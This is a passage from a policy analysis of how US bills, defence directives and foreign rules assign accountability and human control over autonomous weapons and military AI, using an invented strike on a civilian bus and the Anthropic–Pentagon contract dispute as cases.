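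The committee wants the repository to follow aviation safety reporting "to the extent practicable". In the main American system, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and others. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalize people for accidental violations they report within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People report more when they don't expect punishment, but too much protection can hide evidence of misconduct. The committee's draft requires a way for operators to raise concerns "without fear of reprisal", but leaves open whether prosecutors could use a report against the person who filed it.

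The HALO Act handles this tension poorly. It provides confidentiality to people who report concerns about AI, except in cases of "significant misconduct, including violations of law". The drafters may have meant to stop people from hiding their own misconduct by reporting it. Read literally, the exception could also expose a sergeant who reports that a colonel broke the law.

A repository of reports also makes it harder for commanders to claim they did not know about a risk. If earlier reports showed that a target profile matched school buses, a general who approved the profile again could less easily call the next strike unforeseeable.

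Gillibrand's bill requires contractors to report incidents too, but most of the incidents it lists are threats to the security of AI models, such as theft or tampering. The list includes "unauthorized autonomous action", so a contractor might have to report a munition that exceeded its limits, but probably not one that killed civilians while staying within poorly set limits.

### Accountability in the UN drafts

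The experts' December draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This principle applies throughout a weapon's life, so it covers decisions by designers and testers as well as commanders. But responsibility still arises only "in accordance with applicable international law", so the principle doesn't lower the standard of intent or knowledge required for any crime.

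The draft's next paragraph refers to a "chain of human command and control". Stop Killer Robots objected in March that such chains must always be human, presumably because specifying "human" could suggest that another kind exists. The July version kept the requirement for a "responsible chain of command", which Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to preserve. According to the ICRC, it also required a weapon's functions to be traceable and explainable. That could help investigators, but the draft would not create a court, an investigator or a right to compensation.

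### A civilian bus

In this invented case, an enemy moves soldiers to the front in ordinary civilian buses. Drone crews count about 40 buses a day on one road, five of them carrying soldiers. A major on a brigade's intelligence staff writes a target profile that matches any bus on the road, and a colonel approves it for one afternoon. A captain launches a loitering munition. At 3:10 p.m. its software, working exactly as its makers intended, selects a bus and alerts a sergeant, who is supervising six munitions and has ten seconds to abort. The sergeant doesn't react in time, and the munition kills 18 people on their way home from a market.

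The colonel's legal position depends mainly on what the colonel knew. A colonel who had seen the count would have known that 35 of the 40 buses were civilian, and that a munition that could not tell them apart had about an 87.5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian one. Such an attack is indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. A court-martial could consider murder through wanton disregard for life, or manslaughter. At the ICC, if it had jurisdiction, a defence lawyer might argue that 87.5 per cent is not virtual certainty. That argument would be much weaker if the colonel had approved three such flights on different days, because the chance of hitting at least one civilian bus would then be 1 − (1/8)³, or about 99.8 per cent.

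If the major never passed on the count and the colonel never asked for it, both were probably negligent. They might face a charge of dereliction, but judging by Kunduz, a reprimand or the loss of a command is more likely. If the police had told the brigade that the road was closed to civilians, and the colonel had good reason to believe them, there may be no offence.

The captain followed an order, which is a defence unless a person of ordinary sense would have known the order was unlawful. "Attack any bus" comes close to such an order if the captain knew civilians used the road. The sergeant has the best defence, since nobody can reliably check six video feeds in ten seconds.

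| Regime | Who could answer, and how | What an investigator must establish | Most useful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC, if it has jurisdiction | The colonel, and perhaps the major, could face charges | Intent, or near-certainty that civilians would die | The bus count and proof of who saw it |
| Command responsibility | The colonel's superiors could face charges | A crime by the colonel or major, which a superior failed to prevent or punish | Reports sent up the chain before and after the strike |
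| State responsibility | The United States could owe compensation | An indiscriminate attack or a failure to take precautions | The target profile, intelligence and legal advice |
| US military law | The colonel, major or captain could face trial or discipline | Anything from neglect to wanton disregard for life | Orders, training files and messages |
| Suit against the maker | The company could owe damages, but probably would not | A defect, and a way around the company's defences | Specifications, test results and software version |
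| HALO Act | The bill names a senior officer, but adds no penalty | Who had the highest command authority over the munition | The designation and the engagement log |
| Gillibrand bill | The department names a decision-maker or chain, but the bill adds no penalty | Who had authority that day, and whether Congress had approved the munition | The approval file and a current list of officers |
| Senate committee's draft | The department may have to change its practices, but the draft adds no penalty | What the munition selected, and why | The engagement log and earlier near misses |
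| UN drafts | The state and individuals answer under existing law | The same as under that law | Evidence that traces the attack back to the profile |

The company would have the easiest case, because the munition found a bus, the kind of target the brigade had asked for. The victims' families could not expect much from an American court either. The government would more likely offer them a payment without admitting liability, as it has after other mistaken strikes.

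The definition in the committee's draft could keep this munition out of both the log and the repository. Under it, a weapon is not autonomous "solely because" it uses autonomous terminal guidance to find and track a "target class" that an operator chose by the time of launch. The department could argue that "buses on this road" is a target class. That argument is weaker than the opposing one, because terminal guidance means steering in the last part of a flight, not searching a road for an afternoon, and because a separate exception for weapons that home in on an *individually* designated target would have little purpose if choosing a whole class were enough. Congress could remove the ambiguity by deleting the word "class".

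Even if the draft covers the munition, the repository might not include the most important warning. Suppose that a week earlier, another sergeant had aborted an attack on a bus full of children under the same profile. The munition had not malfunctioned. Its target matched the commander's intent, because the commander had approved every bus. The incident would fit the general term "near-miss", but not the draft's specific reporting categories, which mostly describe failures of the system or of human control over it. A category for attacks that endangered civilians, whatever the cause, would have required the brigade to report it.

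## How Congress makes and enforces the US rules

Congress never voted on Directive 3000.09, so the department can weaken or delete its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" without outside approval. A December 2023 law requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, but the committees can't block the change. Three administrations in a row kept the standard, so its removal was mostly a theoretical worry until 2026, when it became a practical concern.

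### From "any lawful use" to an order for a new directive

On 9 January 2026, as part of a new AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days. A company that accepted the term would give up any limits of its own that were stricter than the law. The heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" introduces the strategy's passage on what "responsible AI" should mean in future.

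No US statute forbids a weapon that chooses its own targets. If a company sold the Army image-recognition software for any lawful use, it could not object when the Army put the software into a loitering munition that searches for targets without a radio link. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons would still require a senior review, but the department can waive or remove that requirement.

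Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused the term. It had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million and accepted most military uses, but it wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons without a person, not that such weapons would always be wrong. He was also concerned that much mass surveillance is legal. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life.

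Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to agree. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

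Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, because she thought the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the department had made under a different statute. Both orders were based on free speech and procurement law, and neither court decided what the military may do with an autonomous weapon.

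The department did not need Anthropic's consent because it could use another company's models. OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the deadline. OpenAI's published contract language bars the department from using the company's system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The directive has no general rule that a person must control each attack, so this promise is weaker than it first appears. The contract cites the directive by its January 2023 date, and OpenAI argued that this would hold the department to that version even if the policy later changed.

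A contract still binds only one supplier's product, and the two parties can amend it in private. Elissa Slotkin introduced her bill on 17 March, less than three weeks after Anthropic's deadline. It covers both uses that the company had refused and adds the ban on AI in nuclear launches. The Senate Armed Services Committee later took up the same subjects, though Liang found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those that other Democratic senators had proposed.

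On 5 June, Trump ordered the department to rewrite Directive 3000.09. No new version appears to have been issued, so the 2023 text still applies. Even with the notice law, outsiders may not find out whether the directive has changed, because the committees don't have to publish what the department tells them.

### The House draft

The House provision predates the president's memorandum, so it was not a response to it. Drafters had written the provision by late May. The House Armed Services Committee approved the whole bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk, one day before Trump signed the memorandum. JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the provision, section 1513, in the approved bill.

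The chairman's draft of that section, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would give the Secretary of Defense a year to update the department's policies, "including by revising" Directive 3000.09. Besides autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive already covers, the new policies would have to govern AI that supports or materially influences decisions on the use of force. The draft lists software for operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and "weaponeering" (working out which weapon to use against a target). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* concentrates on this part of the proposal. It is the most valuable part because it would finally bring programs like Maven, which the directive's rules on weapons don't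 cover, under a written policy.

The draft is much less definite about what the policies should require. The department would have to sort systems into categories by factors such as autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of an error, and set rules for each category on approval, testing, training, records and periodic review. Rules on operator intervention and override would have to be "realistic and combat-effective". The department would also need procedures for "rapidly fielding" a system after a material change to its software, and rules for systems in temporary use, both of which favour speed.

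The section does not contain the words "human judgment", so the department could delete its central standard from the directive and still comply, as long as the new version included something on each listed subject. Another clause requires the policies to be consistent with "applicable Department policies and regulations", which is a weak safeguard when the department is rewriting those policies. The section also does not require the department to suspend any current programme while it writes them.

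The neighbouring section 1512 sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, which gives some idea of the committee's priorities. These are general services for many parts of the department rather than software for a single weapon, and the usual testing rules would still apply. But a staff officer could use such a service to help plan a strike, and it might be available eleven months before the policy on how to use it.

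### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate committee finished its own draft on 10 June, five days after the memorandum. Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced their bill only two days earlier, and Mark Kelly and Suhas Subramanyam had introduced theirs on 4 June. Liang reports that the Republican majority still accepted much of both bills into the base text, the version the committee starts from. Senators seldom get an idea that is new to their colleagues into a draft so quickly, so the committee's staff had probably been working on the text before the bills became public.

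Republicans may have found the language easy to accept because it doesn't oppose autonomous weapons. The Coons-Reed text in the U.S. Senate would add section 4577 to title 10. The first policy in that section is "to maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities", and the same sentence also calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

Under section 1513 of the House draft, Congress would give the department a list of subjects and ask it to write a policy on them. The Senate committee would put the main requirements into law: appropriate human judgment, "ultimate human responsibility", testing before fielding, and the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The department would still interpret those phrases generously, but it could not remove them.

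According to Liang, the committee's draft would require weapons to comply with international law, rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy". The department writes its own policy and rules of engagement, so it could change those parts of the requirement itself.

### The negotiated text of 8 December

The House passed its bill in July, but the Senate never passed one because the vote to begin debate fell short of the required 60. The leaders of the two committees therefore negotiated a compromise between the House bill and the draft the Senate committee had reported on 16 June, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's release of the result. Most senators had no chance to offer amendments on autonomous weapons, and they probably won't get one now, because both chambers usually vote on such a compromise without changing it.

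It remains unconfirmed whether the compromise contains the House provision, the Senate committee's, a mixture of the two or neither. The table of contents for the first two titles, on buying weapons and on research, has no heading about human judgment in the use of force. Such a provision could still appear in a later title, since the House had placed section 1513 in Title XV, on cyberspace. The sections on autonomy in the first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives text are mostly about acquiring it. They include "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed surface vessels and a plan for autonomous capabilities in reconnaissance units.

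A heading alone would not show whether the weapons provisions survived intact. The House draft had a section titled "Budget Review and Certification", under which an under secretary would certify whether parts of the research budget were adequate. In the December text, the corresponding heading is "Budget review and guidance". If negotiators treated the weapons provisions in the same way, a section with a familiar name could have lost its main duty. The joint explanatory statement, which section 5 of the new text refers to, should show what happened, because negotiators normally use such statements to note which provisions of the two versions they kept, changed or dropped.

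Both chambers must still pass the compromise, and Trump could veto it. Congress has overridden an NDAA veto only once, on 1 January 2021, after an earlier veto by Trump. If the compromise included neither draft, the sponsors would have to introduce their proposals again in the Congress that opens in January 2027.

### Fixing a standard by its date

Slotkin's bill protects the 2023 directive from later changes by citing it by date. Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), does the same for the department's ethical principles for AI, as they stood on 1 January 2025. The department adopted those five principles in 2020, and the last requires that people be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Schiff's date is nineteen days before Trump returned to office and a year before Hegseth's strategy redefined responsible AI.

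The date matters because without it judges would have to guess which version of the directive applies. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a statute's reference to a general body of law usually means that law as it develops, while a reference to a specific statute usually means the text as it stood when the reference was enacted. How a court would treat an undated reference to a department's directive is less clear. With a date in the text, the department could issue a stricter directive but not a looser one, at least for the weapons the bill covers.

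Suppose that in spring 2027 the department issues a new directive that drops the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires only that a weapon carry out the commander's intent. The table shows, for each text, what would remain of the old standard if that text had become law by then.

| Text | Effect of the new directive |
|---|---|
| Law in force in early December 2026 | The phrase disappears; the department must notify Congress within 30 days |
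| House section 1513 | The phrase can disappear if the directive covers the required subjects |
| Senate committee's draft | The phrase stays in law, but duties to follow "policy" change with the policy |
| Slotkin bill | The 2023 directive still governs AI in autonomous weapons |
| HALO Act | The rules on a designated commander and the older ethical principles stay |
| Gillibrand bill | The ban on most autonomous weapons stays, because it doesn't depend on the directive |
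| Kelly bill | The duty to enable "ultimate human responsibility" stays |
| Beyer bill | The duty of human oversight or approval stays; the rest follows the new directive |

Because Slotkin's bill relies on the 2023 directive as it stood on a fixed date, it would also make the directive's undefined standard and loose waiver part of the law. The directive assigns duties to particular offices, which can change. In the same NDAA draft, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks. After a few such reorganizations, officials would have to work out who now holds the duties assigned in the old text.

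Congress took a middle course in 2015, when it limited the interrogation of detainees to the techniques in an Army field manual. It allowed the Army to revise the manual and ordered a review every three years, but required the department to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect. A similar rule for Directive 3000.09 would let the department correct mistakes and adapt to new weapons. It would also give Congress and the public a month to object before a change took effect, instead of only notifying a few committees a month after the change. None of the bills on autonomous weapons seems to have included such a rule.

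### Money, reports and hearings

If the Senate committee's draft became law, the Army would face no penalty under it for sending the loitering munition to war without the required tests. Section 1513 also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. An officer who ignored the testing rules might face discipline under existing military law, but only if the department chose to pursue it. Otherwise, it would be up to Congress to respond.

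Congress's strongest power is over money. The NDAA sets policy and authorizes programmes, while separate appropriations acts supply the funds. If an appropriations act barred spending on fielding an untested autonomous weapon, an official who spent money on fielding one anyway would break the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits spending that Congress has not allowed. A knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defence appropriations, so he is well placed to propose such a condition.

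Even this threat has limits. In 2014 the Obama administration sent five Guantánamo detainees to Qatar in exchange for a captured American soldier, Bowe Bergdahl, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that an appropriations act required. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the Defense Department had violated the notice requirement, and therefore the Antideficiency Act. The department disagreed, and nobody was punished. There seems to be no record of anybody going to prison under the act. Still, most officials take a funding ban seriously, because their lawyers and accountants will refuse to approve the spending.

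The Senate committee was willing to use hard conditions elsewhere in its bill. According to a summary by PRIA, it would:

- bar the department from spending money to cut American forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days, until officials had made certain certifications;
- forbid new procurement contracts with companies that had not agreed to stop share buybacks and dividends, unless the department approved an investment plan;
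- stop the Air Force from shrinking its fleet of MQ-9 Reaper drones.

The December text still limits cuts to the Reaper fleet, but neither Liang's account of the autonomous weapons provisions nor PRIA's summary mentions a funding condition attached to those provisions. If the summaries are complete, the committee gave the size of the drone fleet stronger protection than human judgment in the use of drones.

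Congress can also hold back a small sum that officials care about. In the NDAA for fiscal 2026, it withheld a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the department handed over some overdue reports and unedited video of its strikes on boats. The same method could work for a late directive or a missing test report, because it pressures the people responsible without taking a weapon away from troops.

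Most existing law on autonomous weapons relies on reports. A December 2024 law requires the department to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The NDAA for fiscal 2026 added a duty to notify Congress of waivers under the directive. The Institute for Law & AI counts this duty among the act's most important AI provisions. Section 1513 would go further. If it became law in late December 2026, a progress report would be due around the end of June 2027, the new policies by the end of that year, and a briefing within 30 days of their completion. Reports would then be due twice a year until the end of 2032.

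Those twice-yearly reports would have to list each system and use under review and whether officials had approved, restricted or suspended it. Members of Congress could then find out whether the reviews ever stop a weapon, but the public might not, because the section doesn't require an unclassified version. For a plan on secret computer networks, the House draft would require the department to submit a classified version and allow it to add an unclassified summary.

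A report is useful only if somebody reads it and acts. Committees can question officials in public hearings, and a chair with enough votes can issue subpoenas. Party control of a chamber therefore matters a lot, because the minority can ask for documents but rarely force their release. Lawmakers' demands for the Pentagon's findings on the Minab school, for example, had produced nothing by late November. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of open friction between Congress and the Pentagon over the Iran war and the firing of senior officers. That friction gives members more reason to write detailed rules, and probably makes the department less willing to volunteer information about how it follows them.

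Individual senators also have some leverage because they can delay military promotions. In 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville held up more than 400 of them for most of the year over the Defense Department's abortion policy. A senator could do the same over an overdue directive, although most of the officers affected would have had nothing to do with it.

Audits can establish facts that hearings don't. GAO could request the loitering munition's test records, compare them with the law's requirements and publish its findings. Such a review often takes a year or more, and the Army may have changed the software several times by then. The department's inspector general can work faster and sees more secret material, but the president can remove the inspector general, as Trump did in January 2025. A bill could require GAO to examine a sample of approvals every year. PRIA's summary lists that kind of review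 for the department's purchases of commercial items.

### Why the courts seldom decide

An American court will hear a case only from someone who has suffered a concrete injury that the court could remedy. A voter who simply dislikes autonomous weapons therefore can't sue. Members of Congress usually can't either, even when the executive ignores a law they voted for, because the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that a general loss of legislative power is not a sufficient injury.

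Victims and their families have the clearest injury, but judges have been reluctant to examine military decisions on their behalf. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to al-Qaeda. The owners sued, and in 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. In 2017 the same court applied that reasoning to a lawsuit by the family of two Yemeni men killed in a 2012 drone strike. One of the judges, Janice Rogers Brown, agreed that precedent required the result, but wrote separately that congressional oversight "is a joke" and doubted that anyone else would check the executive.

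The general law on challenging federal agencies doesn't help much either. It excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", and courts do not usually let outsiders enforce an agency's internal guidance. A directive is therefore a poor basis for a lawsuit. A statute with a definite duty, such as requiring a certificate from the test director before a weapon enters service, would be a better basis because a judge can check for a certificate without second-guessing a commander. A plaintiff would still need the right to sue. The most likely plaintiff might be a manufacturer that had paid for proper tests and lost the contract to a rival that hadn't.

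The Anthropic case fits this pattern. The company could sue because the government had damaged its business, and the judge in San Francisco could rule on that damage without deciding how the military should fight. The company's objection to autonomous weapons was background to the dispute, not the legal issue.

### The Pentagon's objections

In the dispute with Anthropic, the department argued that elected officials and the law, not a company, should decide how the military uses AI. Many people who dislike the "any lawful use" policy would agree with that. But the law contains very little specifically about autonomous weapons. If the department wants the law to set the limits, it has a weak case for objecting when Congress tries to write some. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urges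 members to use the fiscal 2027 NDAA to write those limits.

Parnell said the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The department could cite this to argue that new limits are unnecessary, but his statement isn't binding, and "involvement" could mean as little as launching the weapon. Still, the statement weakens the claim that a statute would greatly hamper the military, because a rule against something the department has no plans to do should not slow it down.

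The more serious objection is delay, the concern behind Trump's memorandum. An enemy that updates its drones every few weeks will keep doing so while a US weapon awaits an under secretary's approval. The sponsors largely share this concern. Coons and Reed put "maximize" in the first line of their policy, and even the Democrats' *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027* lists faster fielding of capabilities first among the bill's aims. The sponsors reply, in effect, that testing and clear responsibility make commanders more willing to use a weapon. That is plausible for a weapon that takes years to develop, but less convincing for a cheap drone that the enemy will have learned to jam before the tests are over. This is why the details of waivers matter so much.

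Some administrations have also argued that Congress intrudes on the president's role as commander in chief when it regulates operations too closely. Presidents often say so in a statement when signing an NDAA, and then treat the provision as advice. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules "for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". A requirement to test a type of weapon, or to train the people who use it, falls well within that power. A law that decided which officer must approve a particular strike would be easier to challenge, and the HALO Act's provision on a designated commander is closer to such a law than anything in the two NDAA drafts.

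The best argument for leaving the rules in a directive may be that Congress makes drafting mistakes and is slow to correct them. The Coons-Reed bill, for example, misworded its limit on postponing legal reviews. The department could fix a mistake like that in a directive within days. Congress would probably have to wait for the next year's NDAA, and until then the department's lawyers would choose the reading they preferred.

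## Laws and defence policies of other states

No state appears to have enacted a statute that bans autonomous weapons or specifies what a person must do before such a weapon attacks. The US laws in force on these weapons mostly require reports. Elsewhere, a few defence ministries have issued rules to their staff and a few parliaments have passed resolutions. Most governments have only stated a position, often in submissions to the UN Secretary-General for the reports *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025).

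A diplomatic position signals a government's intentions to other states but does not bind its own armed forces. Argentina, for example, supported negotiating a binding treaty in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). This position did not prohibit its armed forces from buying loitering munitions.

General law still applies everywhere. A Dutch or Japanese officer who sends a munition over a busy road must follow the law of armed conflict and could be prosecuted for a war crime. But neither country has a statute that limits how long the munition may search for a target or requires that a person be able to stop it.

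### Military AI in European Union law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, but it does not apply to weapons. Article 2 excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the act's preamble describes international law as the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

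The word "exclusively" matters for software that has both military and other customers. If a company sells the same image-recognition program to an army and a police force, the company must comply with the act because of the police sale, but the army's use stays outside it. A program built only for a loitering munition is outside the act unless somebody later uses it for civilian or police purposes. The act therefore does not require human oversight of software built only to select military targets, although it does require oversight of software that screens job applicants.

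Another EU law deals with autonomous weapons, but only by restricting funding. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" in strikes against humans. The rule is binding, but it does not define "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners prefer, and a member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money. It also covers only strikes against people, so a munition that targets missile launchers could probably receive a grant even though launchers have crews.

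### Britain's rules for its own defence staff

Britain has published more detailed rules than most countries. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand.

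The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire before a sailor could react. The ministry considered a rule that always required live supervision an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" in such a case. The same reasoning could allow the 30-minute search of farmland after jamming cuts the radio link, because the commander set the area, the time and the type of target before launch. In practice, the British phrase is therefore close to the American standard of appropriate human judgment.

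The ministry also wrote that Britain has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop any. This is less of a ban than it sounds, because the policy is only against weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. If setting the limits of a mission counts as involvement, few weapons that an army would want are fully autonomous. A government therefore gives up little by promising not to build one, especially since it remains unclear whether anyone has ever used such a weapon to kill a person, according to FIIA's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), a briefing from a Finnish research institute.

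In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, and the government declined. The Ministry of Defence's internal rulebook on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), does define an autonomous *system*. Under that definition, as under the US directive, a system can be autonomous even if a person is supervising it.

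JSP 936 applies to all staff of the UK Ministry of Defence and distinguishes what they "must" do, which is compulsory, from what they "should" do. For example, teams must state where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible for each agreed use of a system. If the army wanted to use a munition in a city instead of open country, it would have to reconsider both.

The rulebook also covers decision-support software, which most definitions of an autonomous weapon leave out. Its examples include programs that develop courses of action or recommend mission tactics. When AI advises an operator, staff "should" identify other sources of information and where they came from. This resembles the requirement in Don Beyer's bill for a second source for AI-generated targets, but the British provision is only a recommendation and does not require anyone to consult the other source before a strike.

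JSP 936 also overlaps with Elissa Slotkin's error test. If AI replaces or assists people, JSP 936 requires the ministry to consider whether the performance targets for the existing method are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is at least as good overall. As with Slotkin's test, a system could meet this standard by performing well in clear weather, even if it performs poorly in fog.

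Britain's approval process depends on an ethical risk rating:

- minor and moderate risks go to the organization running the project, such as the army;
- major risks go to a ministry-wide body;
- severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

The rating measures the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If a team rates a loitering munition as a severe risk without safeguards, but only a moderate one with an abort button and a digital boundary, the army could approve it without approval from the top of the ministry. If jamming then disables the abort button, the munition may again be a severe risk, which nobody at that level has agreed to. The policy would work better if the rating assumed that at least one safeguard had failed.

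JSP 936 singles out AI "in kinetic effects", which includes weapons, for special attention. It is less clear whether every such project must go to the ministry's central AI unit or only those with a high enough ethical risk.

Enforcement is internal too. Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the Second Permanent Secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a ministry report, covers these officers' work. Under JSP 936, staff are to take a system out of use if it behaves unacceptably, but the policy creates no outside inspector, and the ministry can amend it without a vote in Parliament.

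The cover note describes many of the requirements as an "ideal end state", because the tools for meeting them are still in development. Teams that cannot comply yet should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The rulebook also allows "tailoring" when a requirement doesn't fit a system, if staff assess and manage the added risk. This flexibility reflects how new the field is, but it makes it harder to tell when a team has broken the rules.

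JSP 936 also contains no list of forbidden weapons. The ministry believes that compliance depends on how a system works rather than what it does, and that it can make almost any concept acceptable by changing the design or how people use it. This allows engineers to fix a dangerous weapon instead of abandoning it, but it also prevents officials from ruling out a type of weapon from the start.

Britain prefers internationally agreed norms of use to a new treaty. The ministry argued in 2022 that states would struggle to define full or partial autonomy, and that advances in technology could make a definition obsolete. It proposed identifying the features that would make it impossible for a weapon to comply with the law of armed conflict. In 2025 Britain joined the United States, Japan, South Korea and others in submitting draft articles with prohibitions and other measures based on that law.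 The draft articles appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

Allies that agree on the law can still give their officers different instructions. The Cove, a professional site for the Australian Army, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, including the American one. If a British officer in a joint headquarters approves a target that an American program recommended, JSP 936 applies to the officer's part of the work, but Directive 3000.09's rules on weapons do not cover the program.

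### Japan's review before development

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 on the responsible use of AI in the research and development of military equipment. Officials first sort projects into high and low risk, mainly by how far the AI influences the equipment's destructive effect. For example, a missile that identifies its own targets would be high-risk, and a program that plans the delivery of spare parts would be low-risk.

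High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review, then a technical one. The ministry will not allow research to continue if the reviewers conclude that the project would produce a fully autonomous lethal weapon without human involvement. The technical review covers matters such as whether a person is clearly responsible and whether operators can understand the system.

This is firmer than the British approach in one respect, because it gives officials a category of weapon to reject, and they can do so before the ministry has spent much money on it. But the effect of the guidelines depends on how much human involvement is enough, and they are internal rules that the ministry can revise. Because they deal with research and development, they also contain few instructions for the commander who later uses the weapon, and they might not cover a finished drone bought from abroad.

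### What parliaments have asked for

In July 2018 Belgium's parliament adopted a resolution asking the government to support an international ban on "killer robots" and to ensure that Belgian forces never use them. The resolution is a political request that courts cannot enforce, but a defence minister who ignored it could face questions in parliament or a vote of no confidence.

Belgium's parliament has gone further against other weapons than it did in its 2018 resolution on killer robots. It banned anti-personnel mines by statute in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, before the treaties against either weapon existed. One reason for the difference may be that a mine is much easier to define than a killer robot. The resolution asked the government to help develop an internationally recognized definition. A criminal ban would have needed that definition first, so that Belgian soldiers could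 know which drones were illegal.

The European Parliament passed a resolution on 12 September 2018, by 566 votes to 47. It asked the EU's governments to agree on a common position that would ensure "meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems", including during deployment. It also urged them to work towards negotiations on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that select and attack individual targets without such control.

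The wording of the European Parliament's ban is stricter than anything in the British policy. On a natural reading, it would cover a munition programmed to attack any launcher of a certain model, because the software chooses the individual launcher. In January 2021 the Parliament added that AI must not replace human decisions about life and death, and that autonomous weapons could be lawful only under strict human control.

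None of this binds the member states, because the European Parliament has little power over defence, and EU law does not require any European army to include Parliament's preferred phrase in its orders. Parliament does share power over EU spending programmes, which helps explain why the phrase appears in the rules of the European Defence Fund.

### China's five features and a European alternative

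China has said for years that it would support a treaty against some autonomous weapons. The scope of the ban would depend on a definition in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides the weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have five basic features, and China proposed banning weapons "with all of the five". The table applies these features to the munition that loses its radio link over farmland at 2:08 p.m. and deactivates itself at 2:30.

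| Feature | Meaning in China's paper | Does the munition have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | A sufficient lethal charge and means | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Arguable, since a commander set the task's limits |
| No possibility of termination | No way to end the operation once it starts | Probably not, because the munition ends it at 2:30 |
| Indiscriminate killing | Kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it searches for one model of launcher |
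| Evolution | Learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, its software stays the same during the flight |

China's proposal would ban only weapons that have all five features. The munition certainly has one of these features and perhaps a second, so the ban would not cover it. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a timer or by preventing the software from learning.

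The fourth feature, indiscriminate effect, weakens the proposal further. The law of armed conflict already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so nearly everything that China would ban is already illegal. Armies would also probably have little reason to want a weapon that kills indiscriminately, cannot be stopped and may change its own behaviour.

China described the features as "not limited to" the five it listed. This leaves unclear whether additional features would be further reasons to ban a weapon or further conditions that a weapon must meet before the ban applies. China's next paragraph uses the words "all of the five", which makes the second reading at least as plausible as the first.

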